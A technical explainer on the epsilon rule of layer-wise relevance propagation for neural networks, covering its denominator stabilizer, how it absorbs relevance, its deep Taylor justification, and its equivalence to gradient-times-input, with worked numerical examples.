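# The epsilon rule in layer-wise relevance propagation

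## How relevance propagation works and why its denominator needs a stabilizer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It divides the score behind the prediction among the input features, so that each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence gets a number for its share. The division runs backward from the output to the input, one layer per step. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method along with several formulas for the single step. One of these, the epsilon rule, differs from the simplest formula only by a small term in the denominator, which is there because of a defect in the simple formula.

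### The network and its score

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. To compute a neuron's value, called its activation, the network multiplies each activation in the layer below by the weight of its connection to that neuron, then adds up the products and a number called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. A very common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are set by training.

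In a dense (fully connected) layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, each neuron takes input only from a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. Both layers compute weighted sums, so the same relevance formulas work for both.

A classifier has one output neuron for each class, and the neuron's value is the class score, or logit. Softmax then turns all the logits together into probabilities. LRP normally starts from the logit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the score to explain in the same way for a range of explanation methods.

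Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), a programming guide by one of the inventors of LRP, applies the method to a photograph of a castle. The image network VGG-16 gives the photograph logits of 11.0 for "castle", 9.5 for "church" and 9.4 for "monastery". LRP keeps the 11.0, sets the other scores to zero and spreads the 11.0 over the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. The outline of the castle is red, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue.

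### What relevance measures

Write f(x) for the class score of an input x, and R_i for the relevance of input feature i. The aim is a set of values that add up to the score:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i R_i

R_i is positive when the feature is evidence for the class and negative when it is evidence against it. Relevance differs from sensitivity, which is how much the score would move if a pixel changed slightly. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a picture of a scooter. The empty street in the background has high sensitivity, because motorbike-like shapes painted there would raise the score. But the street as it stands is not evidence of a scooter, so LRP gives it little relevance.

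In a linear model without a bias, the score is a sum of terms, each an input times its weight, and each term is the relevance of its input. A deep network has many layers of such sums with activation functions in between, so its score can't be split into one term per input as directly. LRP applies the linear method to each neuron separately and chains the results.

To give a sensible explanation, a relevance rule has to keep track of signs as well as produce the right total. Bach and colleagues show why with a rule that splits a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The total is correct, but every feature gets the same sign as the score, so nothing in the image can count against the prediction.

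### The basic rule

Take a neuron k and a neuron j in the layer below that feeds into it. Let a_j be the activation of j, w_jk the weight from j to k, and b_k the bias of k. The contribution of j to k is

z_jk = a_j · w_jk

and the pre-activation of k, its value before the activation function, is

z_k = Σ_j z_jk + b_k

Suppose the relevance R_k of the upper neuron is already known. The basic rule, LRP-0, passes down to neuron j a message in proportion to what j supplied:

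R_j←k = (z_jk / z_k) · R_k

Neuron j usually feeds several upper neurons, and its own relevance is the sum of the messages from all of them:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) · R_k

Relevance propagation starts by giving the output neuron for the chosen class its logit as relevance and every other output neuron zero. It then applies the formula layer by layer back to the input. The formula does not include the activation function. Bach and colleagues argue that for functions such as ReLU, which never decrease and map zero to zero, the contributions before activation remain a sensible measure of how much each lower-layer neuron contributed.

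A small network illustrates the rule. Two inputs, with values 1 and 2, feed two hidden ReLU neurons, and there are no biases. The first hidden neuron has weights 3 and −1, so the inputs contribute 3 and −2, and its pre-activation is 1. The second has weights 1 and 1, so the inputs contribute 1 and 2, and its pre-activation is 3. The output neuron weights the hidden neurons by 2 and 1, so the score is 2 + 3 = 5.

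In the backward pass, the hidden neurons receive relevance 2 and 3. The first hidden neuron passes 3/1 · 2 = 6 to the first input and −2/1 · 2 = −4 to the second. The second hidden neuron passes 1 to the first input and 2 to the second. The inputs end up with 7 and −2, which sum to 5. The second input counts against the prediction because the −4 it receives from the first hidden neuron outweighs the 2 it receives from the second.

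### Conservation and the share of the bias

The total relevance in that example was 5 in every layer. This property is called conservation, and it follows from the formula. Without a bias, the contributions to neuron k sum to z_k, so the fractions z_jk / z_k sum to 1 and the messages sum to R_k. According to *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026), conservation is exact when the layer has no bias and no neuron with relevance to pass on has a pre-activation of zero.

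Most real networks do have biases. The contributions from below then sum to z_k − b_k, and the messages from neuron k sum to

R_k · (1 − b_k / z_k)

The bias absorbs part of the relevance when b_k and z_k have the same sign, so that part never reaches the input, and it adds relevance when their signs are opposite. For example, if the contributions sum to 3 and the bias is −1, the pre-activation is 2 and the messages total 1.5 times R_k. Bach and colleagues allow for spreading the difference over the lower neurons if the total must be conserved. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, write conservation with an "approximately equal" sign and name the biases as one reason.

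### The defect at small denominators

The weak point of LRP-0 is the division by z_k. In the small network above, the first hidden neuron received a relevance of 2 and sent down 6 and −4, both larger in magnitude than what it received. A neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.9 has a pre-activation of 0.1, so the fractions are 50 and −49. If its relevance is 1, it sends 50 to one input and −49 to the other. If the second contribution is −4.99 instead, the messages become 500 and −499. For a fixed R_k, the messages can grow without limit as z_k approaches zero, and a tiny change in the input can change them by hundreds.

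Checking conservation does not reveal this problem, because the messages in each of these cases sum to exactly 1.

The fractions explode when large terms cancel and leave a small pre-activation. A small pre-activation is not enough by itself, since contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 also sum to 0.1 but their fractions are only 0.6 and 0.4. The cancelling terms may be contributions of opposite sign, or the bias may cancel the contributions. When the bias does so, the messages also sum to a total far from R_k. For example, if the contributions sum to 2 and the bias is −1.9, the pre-activation is 0.1 and the messages total 20 times R_k.

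The fraction is undefined when its denominator is exactly zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has no bias and all its inputs are zero, its relevance and its pre-activation are both zero. On a computer, dividing one by the other gives "not a number", which then spreads to every neuron below that is connected to it.

How much a small denominator distorts the heatmap also depends on R_k, the relevance of neuron k. In a ReLU network, a neuron with a small positive pre-activation also has a small activation, and under LRP-0 its relevance shrinks with its activation. This offsets the growth of the fractions, which is why LRP-0 is related to gradients.

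### The epsilon rule

Bach and colleagues dealt with the unbounded messages by pushing the denominator away from zero. They fix a number epsilon in advance, zero or larger, and distinguish two cases:

R_j←k = z_jk / (z_k + epsilon) · R_k, if z_k ≥ 0

R_j←k = z_jk / (z_k − epsilon) · R_k, if z_k < 0

LRP-epsilon adds a stabilizer, epsilon · sign(z_k), to the denominator z_k of LRP-0, where sign(0) counts as +1. When epsilon is zero, the rule is the same as LRP-0.

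The second case subtracts epsilon from negative pre-activations because adding it could make the denominator zero. For example, a pre-activation of −0.1 plus an epsilon of 0.1 is zero. Subtracting epsilon instead moves the denominator further from zero. Negative pre-activations can carry relevance in networks that use the hyperbolic tangent as their activation function, for example, or at an output neuron with a negative logit.

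With a positive epsilon, the denominator is always at least epsilon in size. No message can therefore be larger than |z_jk| / epsilon times the size of R_k. For a first contribution of 5 and an epsilon of 0.1, that puts a ceiling of 50 on the fraction, however close to zero the pre-activation comes:

| Contributions | z_k | Fractions under LRP-0 | Fractions with epsilon = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −4 | 1 | 5 and −4 | 4.5 and −3.6 |
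| 5 and −4.9 | 0.1 | 50 and −49 | 25 and −24.5 |
| 5 and −4.99 | 0.01 | 500 and −499 | 45.5 and −45.4 |
| 5 and −4.999 | 0.001 | 5,000 and −4,999 | 49.5 and −49.5 |

A ceiling of 50 is still high, and a much smaller epsilon would make it far higher. The fractions in the last column also no longer sum to 1, because the stabilizer removes some relevance. Strictly speaking, the epsilon rule therefore breaks the conservation constraint that Bach and colleagues use to define LRP.

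### From safeguard to filter

Bach and colleagues introduced epsilon to prevent unbounded values, and they called such terms "numerical stabilizers". They left the stabilizer out of their heatmaps of handwritten digits because, they said, it makes relevance leak from one layer to the next. For photographs, however, they showed heatmaps with an epsilon of 0.01 next to heatmaps with an epsilon of 100, which is far larger than avoiding division by zero requires. The larger setting gave coarser maps with less negative relevance, and they offered a tentative explanation for this.

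Samek, Arras and colleagues later took up this second use. They describe the epsilon term as absorbing relevance where the contributions to a neuron are "weak or contradictory", and they consider this loss intentional because it improves the explanation's signal-to-noise ratio. On this view, epsilon is a filter, and the choice of its size affects the relevance map.

Recent work still uses the stabilizer both to avoid division by zero and to smooth the result, often under the same symbol. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a current software package, describes epsilon as a small positive constant "to avoid division by zero". *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) likewise calls it "a small stabilizing constant". By contrast, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*,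 set epsilon to 0.1 for a small network that forecasts a chaotic system. They call this value relatively large and say that it damps neurons with small pre-activations and smooths the result.

Montavon's code adds 0.000000001 to the denominator in every layer, only to prevent division by zero. In the middle layers it also adds a second term, 0.1 or 0.25 times the typical size (the root mean square) of the layer's pre-activations. The phrase "we used LRP-epsilon" could refer to either practice, so anyone judging a published map has to find the value used.

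### Other rules and mixtures of rules

Two related rules, alpha-beta and gamma, often appear alongside the epsilon rule. The alpha-beta rule splits relevance separately over the positive and negative contributions and weights the two parts by alpha and beta, usually with alpha − beta = 1. The common setting of alpha = 1 and beta = 0 ignores negative contributions. The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + gamma before splitting the relevance, which favors positive contributions without discarding the negative ones.

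A single explanation can use several of these rules, each in different layers. Samek, Arras and colleagues explain an image of a rooster with LRP-epsilon in the dense layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. The *LRP* documentation for Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, also describes the rule as a choice made for each layer. Higgs and colleagues say that whoever makes this choice should justify it. In their network, switching one layer from epsilon to alpha-beta visibly changed which states of the system looked important.

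## What the stabilizer absorbs

The epsilon rule shrinks all the messages a neuron passes to the layer below by the same factor, which depends only on epsilon and the neuron's pre-activation. This factor determines which neurons lose relevance and how much is left after many layers.

### The pass-through factor

Multiplying and dividing the LRP-epsilon message by z_k separates this factor from the basic rule:

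R_j←k = (z_jk / z_k) · R_k · z_k / (z_k + epsilon · sign(z_k))

The product (z_jk / z_k) · R_k is the LRP-0 message. In the fraction that follows it, z_k and the stabilizer have the same sign, so the signs cancel and leave the pass-through factor:

|z_k| / (|z_k| + epsilon)

The remainder is the absorbed share, the part of the relevance that the stabilizer removes:

epsilon / (|z_k| + epsilon)

A neuron whose pre-activation is equal in size to epsilon passes on half of its relevance. At nine times epsilon it passes on 90%, and at 99 times epsilon 99%. When the pre-activation z_k is much smaller in size than epsilon, the fraction passed on is close to |z_k| / epsilon, so a neuron at a hundredth of epsilon passes on about 1%. There is no threshold below which a neuron passes on nothing.

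Bach and colleagues point out that a very large epsilon absorbs all the relevance. The pattern of the messages remains, however. Once epsilon is much larger than every pre-activation in the layer, all the denominators are close to epsilon in size. Doubling epsilon then roughly halves every message, so a heatmap scaled to its own maximum hardly changes.

### The bias and the layer total

When a neuron has a bias, the bias and the stabilizer both change the total of its messages. Bach and colleagues give the combined result. If z_k is zero or positive, the messages from neuron k sum to

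R_k · (1 − (b_k + epsilon) / (z_k + epsilon))

and if z_k is negative, they sum to

R_k · (1 − (b_k − epsilon) / (z_k − epsilon))

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which applies LRP to a type of recurrent network, treats the bias as one more input neuron with a constant activation of 1. This neuron receives a share of the relevance like any other, and keeps it because it has no connections to a lower layer. The stabilizer can be treated the same way, as an extra input that contributes epsilon · sign(z_k) and exists only in the backward pass.

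The earlier neuron has contributions that sum to 3 and a bias of −1, so its messages total 1.5 times R_k under LRP-0. With an epsilon of 0.2, the denominator is 2.2, and the real inputs together get 3/2.2 (about 1.36) times R_k. The bias gets −0.45 times R_k and the stabilizer 0.09 times R_k, which brings the sum back to R_k.

The bias and the stabilizer can also offset each other. If z_k is positive and the bias equals −epsilon, the messages sum to R_k even though the stabilizer has shrunk each one.

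For a whole layer without biases, *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* gives the difference between the total that arrives and the total that leaves:

Σ_k R_k − Σ_j R_j = Σ_k epsilon / (|z_k| + epsilon) · R_k

This difference, the conservation residual, is a signed sum. Suppose epsilon is 0.2, one neuron has relevance 2 and a pre-activation of 1.8, and another has relevance −1 and a pre-activation of 0.2. They pass on 1.8 and −0.5. The total rises from 1 to 1.3 because the stabilizer removed more negative relevance than positive. In other cases the positive and negative amounts removed cancel, and the residual is close to zero even though individual neurons have lost half of their relevance.

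The stabilizer absorbs little relevance when epsilon is tiny. The hyperbolic paper uses 0.000001 in its experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, so a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.001 loses only 0.1% of its relevance. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) assumes in a proof that the stabilizer is small enough to neglect, and adds that conservation requires this. With a larger epsilon, anyone who needs exact totals has to account for the residual. One way is to use the framework that Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) present in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*, which fixes the total relevance at one.

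### Three neurons compared

The table applies the rule to three neurons without biases. Each has relevance 1, and epsilon is 0.2.

| Neuron | Contributions | z_k | LRP-0 messages | Pass-through factor | LRP-epsilon messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Contradictory | 5 and −4.8 | 0.2 | 25 and −24 | 0.5 | 12.5 and −12 |
| Strong | 3 and 2 | 5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.962 | 0.577 and 0.385 |

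The weak neuron and the contradictory neuron each lose half of their relevance, while the strong neuron loses about 4%. The first two lose the same share because both have a pre-activation of 0.2, and pre-activation is the only property of a neuron that affects the pass-through factor. The weak neuron's pre-activation is low because it gets little input, and the contradictory neuron's is low because nearly all of its large input cancels.

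Descriptions of the rule often mention both cases together, as in the phrase "weak or contradictory" from Samek and colleagues. The phrase also appears in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* and in *ECQx* (2021), a paper on compressing neural networks. Both kinds of neuron can lose much of their relevance, but contradiction alone does not cause a large loss. A neuron with contributions of 50 and −45 has a pre-activation of 5, the same as the strong neuron. It also loses only about 4%, although 90% of its positive input cancels, and its messages are still 9.6 and −8.7.

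### What happens to a weak contribution

Some descriptions go further and say that epsilon suppresses weak individual contributions. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compare combinations of LRP rules by how well they locate objects in photographs. They write that epsilon serves to "diminish the effect of recessive (e.g. weak and noisy) mappings", and in their formula a mapping is a single contribution z_jk.

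Taken literally, this is wrong, because epsilon shrinks all of a neuron's messages by the same proportion. A neuron with contributions of 4.9 and 0.1, relevance 1 and the same epsilon of 0.2 has a pre-activation of 5, so both messages shrink by about 4%, from 0.98 to 0.942 and from 0.02 to 0.0192. The large message remains 49 times the small one. The contribution of 5 to the contradictory neuron loses half of its message, which is thirteen times the share that the weak contribution of 0.1 loses.

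The stabilizer multiplies all of a neuron's messages by the same factor, so the ranking of the neuron's inputs never changes. Bach and colleagues propose, as a sensible constraint on relevance rules, that a larger positive contribution should never get a smaller message when the neuron has positive relevance and its contributions have a positive sum. They note that their formulas satisfy this constraint. The epsilon rule also preserves the exact ratios between messages.

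LRP-epsilon filters relevance according to the upper neuron it comes from, regardless of the size of each contribution. In the table, suppose that lower neuron A feeds only the weak neuron and lower neuron B supplies only the contribution of 2 to the strong neuron. Under LRP-0, A has relevance 0.5 and B has 0.4. Under LRP-epsilon, A drops to 0.25 and B to 0.385, so B now ranks higher. A loses a larger share of its relevance because it feeds the weak neuron.

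Kohlbrenner and colleagues' wording holds for a neuron whose contributions are all weak and add up to little. But a hundred contributions of 0.05 to the same neuron also add up to 5, and each keeps 96% of its message. Elsewhere in their chapter, Samek and colleagues write more accurately that the stabilizer drives the relevance of neurons with "weak net contributions" toward zero. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* observes that a large epsilon tends to keep only the most salient factors of an explanation. By the same arithmetic, the surviving factors are those that reach the output through neurons with large pre-activations.

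### Contradictory neurons can still send large messages

Halving the contradictory neuron's messages still leaves 12.5 and −12, about 20 times the size of the strong neuron's messages. The absorbed share measures the net relevance a neuron loses and is a poor guide to the size of its remaining messages. With contributions of 5 and −4.99, the neuron loses 95% of its relevance but still sends 23.8 to one input and −23.8 to the other. On a heatmap, these messages would appear as a strong red spot and a strong blue spot whose values nearly cancel.

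Raising epsilon reduces these messages, but if the two neurons have equal relevance, the contradictory neuron's larger message stays larger than the strong neuron's. The first is 5/(0.2 + epsilon) and the second is 3/(5 + epsilon), so the first always has the larger numerator and the smaller denominator. Their ratio falls from about 42 at an epsilon of zero to about 22 at 0.2, and approaches 5/3 as epsilon grows.

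Equal relevance is a hard test, however, because neurons with smaller activations in a ReLU network usually receive less relevance. If each neuron's relevance instead equals its activation, the contradictory neuron has 0.2 and the strong neuron has 5. Under LRP-0, the contradictory neuron sends 5 and −4.8, and the strong neuron sends 3 and 2. With an epsilon of 0.2, the contradictory neuron sends 2.5 and −2.4, and the strong neuron sends 2.9 and 1.9. The largest of the four messages now comes from the strong neuron, as users of the filter intend, although the contradictory neuron still sends large messages.

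When relevance follows activation in this way, a neuron with a small pre-activation starts with little relevance, and the pass-through factor then removes most of it. For pre-activations well below epsilon, the relevance passed down is roughly proportional to the square of the pre-activation.

### Losses over many layers

Small losses in each layer compound over a deep network because the fractions of relevance passed on multiply. If every neuron passes on 90% of its relevance, about 35% remains after ten layers (0.9 to the tenth power). At 99% per layer, about 90% would remain, and at 50%, only about 0.1%.

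In a real network the factors differ from neuron to neuron, so the loss depends on the path. Xiong and colleagues call a path with one neuron in each layer a walk, and they define the relevance of any set of neurons as a sum over walks. The epsilon rule multiplies each walk's LRP-0 relevance by the pass-through factors of all the neurons that pass relevance down along it. For example, two walks might have equal relevance under LRP-0 and each pass through ten such neurons. If the pre-activations on the first walk are nine times epsilon, each factor is 0.9 and the walk keeps 35% of its relevance. If those on the second are four times epsilon, each factor is 0.8 and the walk keeps about 11%, less than a third as much.

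Only these differences between walks change the explanation. If every factor in the network were 0.9, the input relevances would add up to 35% of the score but keep the same proportions as under LRP-0. After the usual rescaling for display, the two heatmaps would be identical. A low total at the input therefore shows that the stabilizer absorbed relevance, but finding out whether it filtered anything requires comparing the two maps.

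### The deep Taylor interpretation

Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), offers a justification for adding the stabilizer to the denominator. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a chosen reference point plus one term for each input. Each term is the slope with respect to that input, multiplied by the input's distance from the reference point. The theory treats these terms as relevance.

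Deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate expansion at each neuron, which avoids the difficulty of expanding a whole deep network at once. Samek and colleagues model the relevance of a ReLU neuron as its activation multiplied by a constant c_k:

R_k = c_k · max(0, Σ_j z_jk + b_k)

At an output neuron with a positive logit, this is exact with c_k = 1. In lower layers it is an approximation, since c_k depends on everything above. Samek and colleagues argue that nested sums weaken this dependence enough that c_k can be treated as constant.

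To obtain the epsilon rule, they take as the reference point the actual activations of the lower layer, all multiplied by the same number delta:

delta = epsilon / (z_k + epsilon)

For an active neuron, delta is the absorbed share. The activation of neuron j lies at a distance of (1 − delta) · a_j from the reference point, and the slope is w_jk · c_k. The term for neuron j is therefore

(1 − delta) · a_j · w_jk · c_k = (1 − delta) · z_jk · c_k

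Here 1 − delta is the pass-through factor, z_k / (z_k + epsilon), and c_k equals R_k / z_k. Substituting both gives z_jk / (z_k + epsilon) · R_k, which is the LRP-epsilon message. No higher-order terms remain, because an active ReLU neuron is a linear function of its inputs.

The value at the reference point, called the zero-order term, belongs to no particular input. Without a bias, multiplying all the activations by delta also multiplies the pre-activation by delta, so the zero-order term is

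delta · z_k · c_k = delta · R_k = epsilon / (z_k + epsilon) · R_k

The zero-order term of the Taylor expansion equals the absorbed relevance. As epsilon goes to zero, the reference point moves to the origin, this term vanishes, and the rule becomes LRP-0.

With a bias, the same calculation gives a zero-order term of (b_k + epsilon) / (z_k + epsilon) · R_k, which matches Bach and colleagues' formula. But the expansion is valid only if the neuron is still active at the reference point, which requires a bias greater than −epsilon. The earlier neuron with a bias of −1 doesn't meet this condition when epsilon is 0.2. At its reference point the contributions sum to only 0.27, so the pre-activation is −0.73 and the ReLU gives zero. The slope there is also zero, so a Taylor expansion would assign no relevance to any input. The epsilon rule still produces messages for such a neuron, but this derivation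 doesn't justify them.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove a general form of this requirement, which is that the reference point must lie in the same linear region as the input (a region where the gradient is constant). They tested a common version of the method on a small network and found that many samples had reference points outside the input's region.

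### Does a nearer reference point explain the stability?

Samek and colleagues use the theory to explain why LRP-epsilon is more stable than LRP-0. LRP-0 uses the origin as its reference point, which they consider too far from the data and therefore likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. The stabilizer moves the reference point closer to the data, which they say "provides a better contextualization".

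The reference point moves closer to the data, and it moves most for the problematic neurons. In the three-neuron example, delta is 0.5 for the weak neuron and the contradictory neuron, so their reference points lie halfway between the origin and the data. Delta is only 0.04 for the strong neuron, so its reference point stays close to the origin.

But the reference point moves along the straight line from the origin to the data. Its distance to each input shrinks in the same proportion and the slopes stay the same, so every message shrinks by the same factor. The contradictory neuron's negative message is 96% as large as its positive one both before and after the move. Any irrelevant inputs that the distant reference point had brought into this neuron's explanation would remain there in the same proportions.

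Moving the reference point in another direction can change the proportions. For inputs that can take any real value, the rule in the 2015 deep Taylor paper uses the nearest point at which the neuron's relevance is zero, and therefore splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Suppose the contradictory neuron has two inputs of 1 and weights of 5 and −4.8. The nearest such point is only 0.03 away from the data, compared with 0.71 for the epsilon rule's reference point and 1.41 for the origin. The messages become 0.52 and 0.48. Both are small and positive, and they sum to 1, so no relevance is lost, but they no longer show that the second input lowered the neuron's activation. The explanation therefore depends on more than the reference point's distance from the data.

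The denominator explains the gain in stability without any reference point. If the second contribution to the contradictory neuron changes from −4.8 to −4.9, the pre-activation falls from 0.2 to 0.1. For a fixed relevance of 1, the first message doubles under LRP-0, from 25 to 50. Under LRP-epsilon, the denominator falls only from 0.4 to 0.3, so the message rises by a third, from 12.5 to 16.7. In the Taylor version, the same change appears as a rise in delta from 0.5 to 0.67, which restates the pass-through factor in geometric terms.

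Finding a reference point that reproduces the epsilon rule is weak evidence for the rule. Sixt and Landgraf show that deep Taylor decomposition can justify any explanation if the reference points may depend on the input to the layer, and the epsilon rule's reference point does depend on it, through both the activations and delta. They disagree with Samek and colleagues, who see the link to reference points as a sign that the LRP rules are more than heuristics.

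The assumption that c_k is constant is also least reliable where the stabilizer absorbs the largest share of relevance. When the layer above also uses the epsilon rule, c_k includes the pass-through factors of that layer's neurons. These factors are nearly constant when pre-activations are far above epsilon, but they vary with the input when pre-activations are near or below epsilon.

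## What the rule gives when epsilon is zero

If every layer of a ReLU network uses LRP-0, the heatmap is identical to that of gradient-times-input, a much simpler method. Gradient-times-input multiplies each input feature's value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that feature, which is the rate at which the score changes as the feature changes. A user who sets epsilon close to zero throughout a ReLU network therefore gets gradient-times-input, with all its weaknesses. The proof also gives a formula for the effect of a larger epsilon.

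### The proof

The proof works down from the output, one layer at a time. It shows that in every layer the relevance of a neuron k equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation:

R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k

At the output neuron, relevance equals the activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation. The activation is the score itself, so the derivative is 1, and LRP starts with the score as the neuron's relevance.

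Now suppose the equation holds for all the neurons in some layer, and take a neuron j in the layer below. Under LRP-0, neuron k sends it the message

R_j←k = (z_jk / z_k) · a_k · ∂f/∂a_k

If k is active, ReLU leaves its pre-activation unchanged, so a_k equals z_k and the two cancel. Since z_jk is a_j · w_jk, this leaves

R_j←k = a_j · w_jk · ∂f/∂a_k

If k is inactive, its activation and relevance are zero, so its message is zero too. (When z_k is exactly zero, the formula gives 0/0, which has to count as zero.) Adding up the messages gives

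R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · ∂f/∂a_k, summed over the active neurons k

By the chain rule, this sum is ∂f/∂a_j. A small increase in a_j changes the activation of each active neuron k by w_jk times as much and leaves the inactive neurons at zero. So R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j, which is the same equation one layer further down. Repeating the step until the input gives

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

This holds for the small network used earlier, with inputs of 1 and 2. Both of its hidden neurons are active, so the derivative of the score is 2 · 3 + 1 · 1 = 7 for the first input and 2 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = −1 for the second. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 7 and −2, the same relevances as LRP-0.

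Because z_k cancels, a pre-activation near zero can't make the messages explode in such a network. Contributions of 5 and −4.99 sum to 0.01, but their messages are 5 · ∂f/∂a_k and −4.99 · ∂f/∂a_k.

The derivative ∂f/∂a_k is also the factor c_k in the deep Taylor model of Samek and colleagues. It stays constant unless a change in the input switches a neuron above k on or off, in which case it can jump.

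### Conditions for the equality

The cancellation happens only when the activation function's output equals its slope times its input. ReLU and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, both have this property. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) state the condition as piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but its slope is zero at a pre-activation of 8. Gradient-times-input then sends nothing through the neuron, while LRP-0 still passes its relevance on.

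The denominator also has to include the bias. For the earlier neuron, whose contributions sum to 3 and whose bias is −1, including the bias makes the messages total 1.5 times the neuron's relevance, which agrees with the gradient. Without the bias in the denominator, the neuron would conserve relevance, but each message would be a third smaller and would no longer agree with the gradient. In a network with biases, gradient-times-input therefore adds up to the score minus the relevance that the biases receive.

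Relevance at the input equals input times gradient only if every layer uses LRP-0. If the lower layers use the alpha-beta rule instead, relevance equals activation times gradient only down to the layer where LRP-0 stops.

Some programs set the starting relevance to 1 instead of the logit, which divides every value in the heatmap by the logit. The pattern stays the same, although a negative logit reverses all the signs.

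The proof holds for max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each patch, as long as LRP sends all the relevance to the location of the maximum. The gradient also goes to that location.

### Three published proofs

Shrikumar and colleagues wrote out LRP-0 for two consecutive layers and showed that the activations of the layer between them cancel. They concluded that gradient-times-input gives the exact result of the epsilon rule as epsilon goes to zero, without the numerical instability of dividing by small numbers.

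They used the equality to argue for their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. In one of their examples, two inputs of −1 switch off a ReLU neuron. If both inputs were zero, the neuron's activation would be 2 and the output would be 0.5. The inputs of −1 lower the output to 0.1, but their gradients are zero, and so is their relevance under LRP-0. A positive epsilon doesn't help, because an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on.

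Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plot, DeepLIFT finds both patterns, but gradient-times-input misses GATA. This is a single example, but because of the equality between LRP-0 and gradient-times-input, it counts equally against both methods.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, gave the layer-by-layer induction for networks with ReLU and max-pooling, counting each bias as an input neuron. They conclude that the heatmap is a valid account of the computation, because for a single input such a network acts exactly like one linear function, and LRP-0 splits that function into its terms. However, they argue that LRP-0 implicitly assumes data without noise, so the heatmap may not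 show what matters in the data.

Marco Ancona and colleagues derived the equality in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* as a special case of a formula that also covers other activation functions. They stated the equality for the epsilon rule, but their proof neglected the stabilizer, so it is exact only for LRP-0.

### Other activation functions

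Let φ be any activation function, so that a_k = φ(z_k). Repeating the proof with φ in place of ReLU gives messages of

R_j←k = a_j · w_jk · φ(z_k)/z_k · c_k

where c_k is R_k / a_k. The ordinary chain rule has the derivative φ′(z_k) where this formula has φ(z_k)/z_k. So Ancona and colleagues describe LRP as the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of each activation function's output to its input replaces its derivative. For ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive.

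For tanh, the ratio of activation to pre-activation differs from the derivative. The two are nearly equal at a pre-activation of 0.1, where the ratio is 0.997 and the derivative is 0.990. At 2, tanh is close to its maximum of 1, so its derivative is only 0.07, but the ratio is 0.48, nearly seven times as large. LRP-0 therefore passes much more relevance through saturated neurons than gradient-times-input does.

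For functions that map zero to zero, such as ReLU and tanh, the ratio is the average slope of the function between 0 and z_k. As z_k approaches zero, the ratio approaches the slope at zero, so it stays bounded even without a stabilizer.

The sigmoid function lacks this protection because it maps zero to 0.5. At a pre-activation of 0.01, its ratio is about 50, although its slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues tested networks with sigmoid or the similar softplus function on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful heatmaps for these networks and concentrated relevance on a few pixels. The researchers suspect this happens because only the stabilizer limits the ratio.

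For GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in transformers, the ratio of output to input and the derivative can have opposite signs. At a pre-activation of −1, the ratio is 0.16 and the derivative is −0.08. Uniform LRP-0 and gradient-times-input are therefore different methods in a GELU network.

### The modified gradient when epsilon is positive

The same argument works for LRP-epsilon in a ReLU network. An active neuron has R_k = z_k · c_k, so its messages are

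R_j←k = z_jk / (z_k + epsilon) · z_k · c_k = a_j · w_jk · z_k / (z_k + epsilon) · c_k

The epsilon rule differs from the ordinary chain rule only in the slope of an active ReLU, which is z_k / (z_k + epsilon) instead of 1. The input relevance is therefore x_i times a modified gradient, computed with this new slope, the pass-through factor, at every active neuron and a slope of zero at every inactive one. The output neuron's own pass-through factor scales the whole heatmap uniformly.

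In the small network, an epsilon of 0.2 gives the two hidden neurons slopes of 0.83 and 0.94, and the output neuron a factor of 0.96. The modified gradient is 5.71 for the first input and −0.70 for the second, so the relevances are 5.71 and −1.40 instead of 7 and −2. The second input loses a larger share of its relevance because its negative relevance comes through the first hidden neuron, which has the smaller pre-activation.

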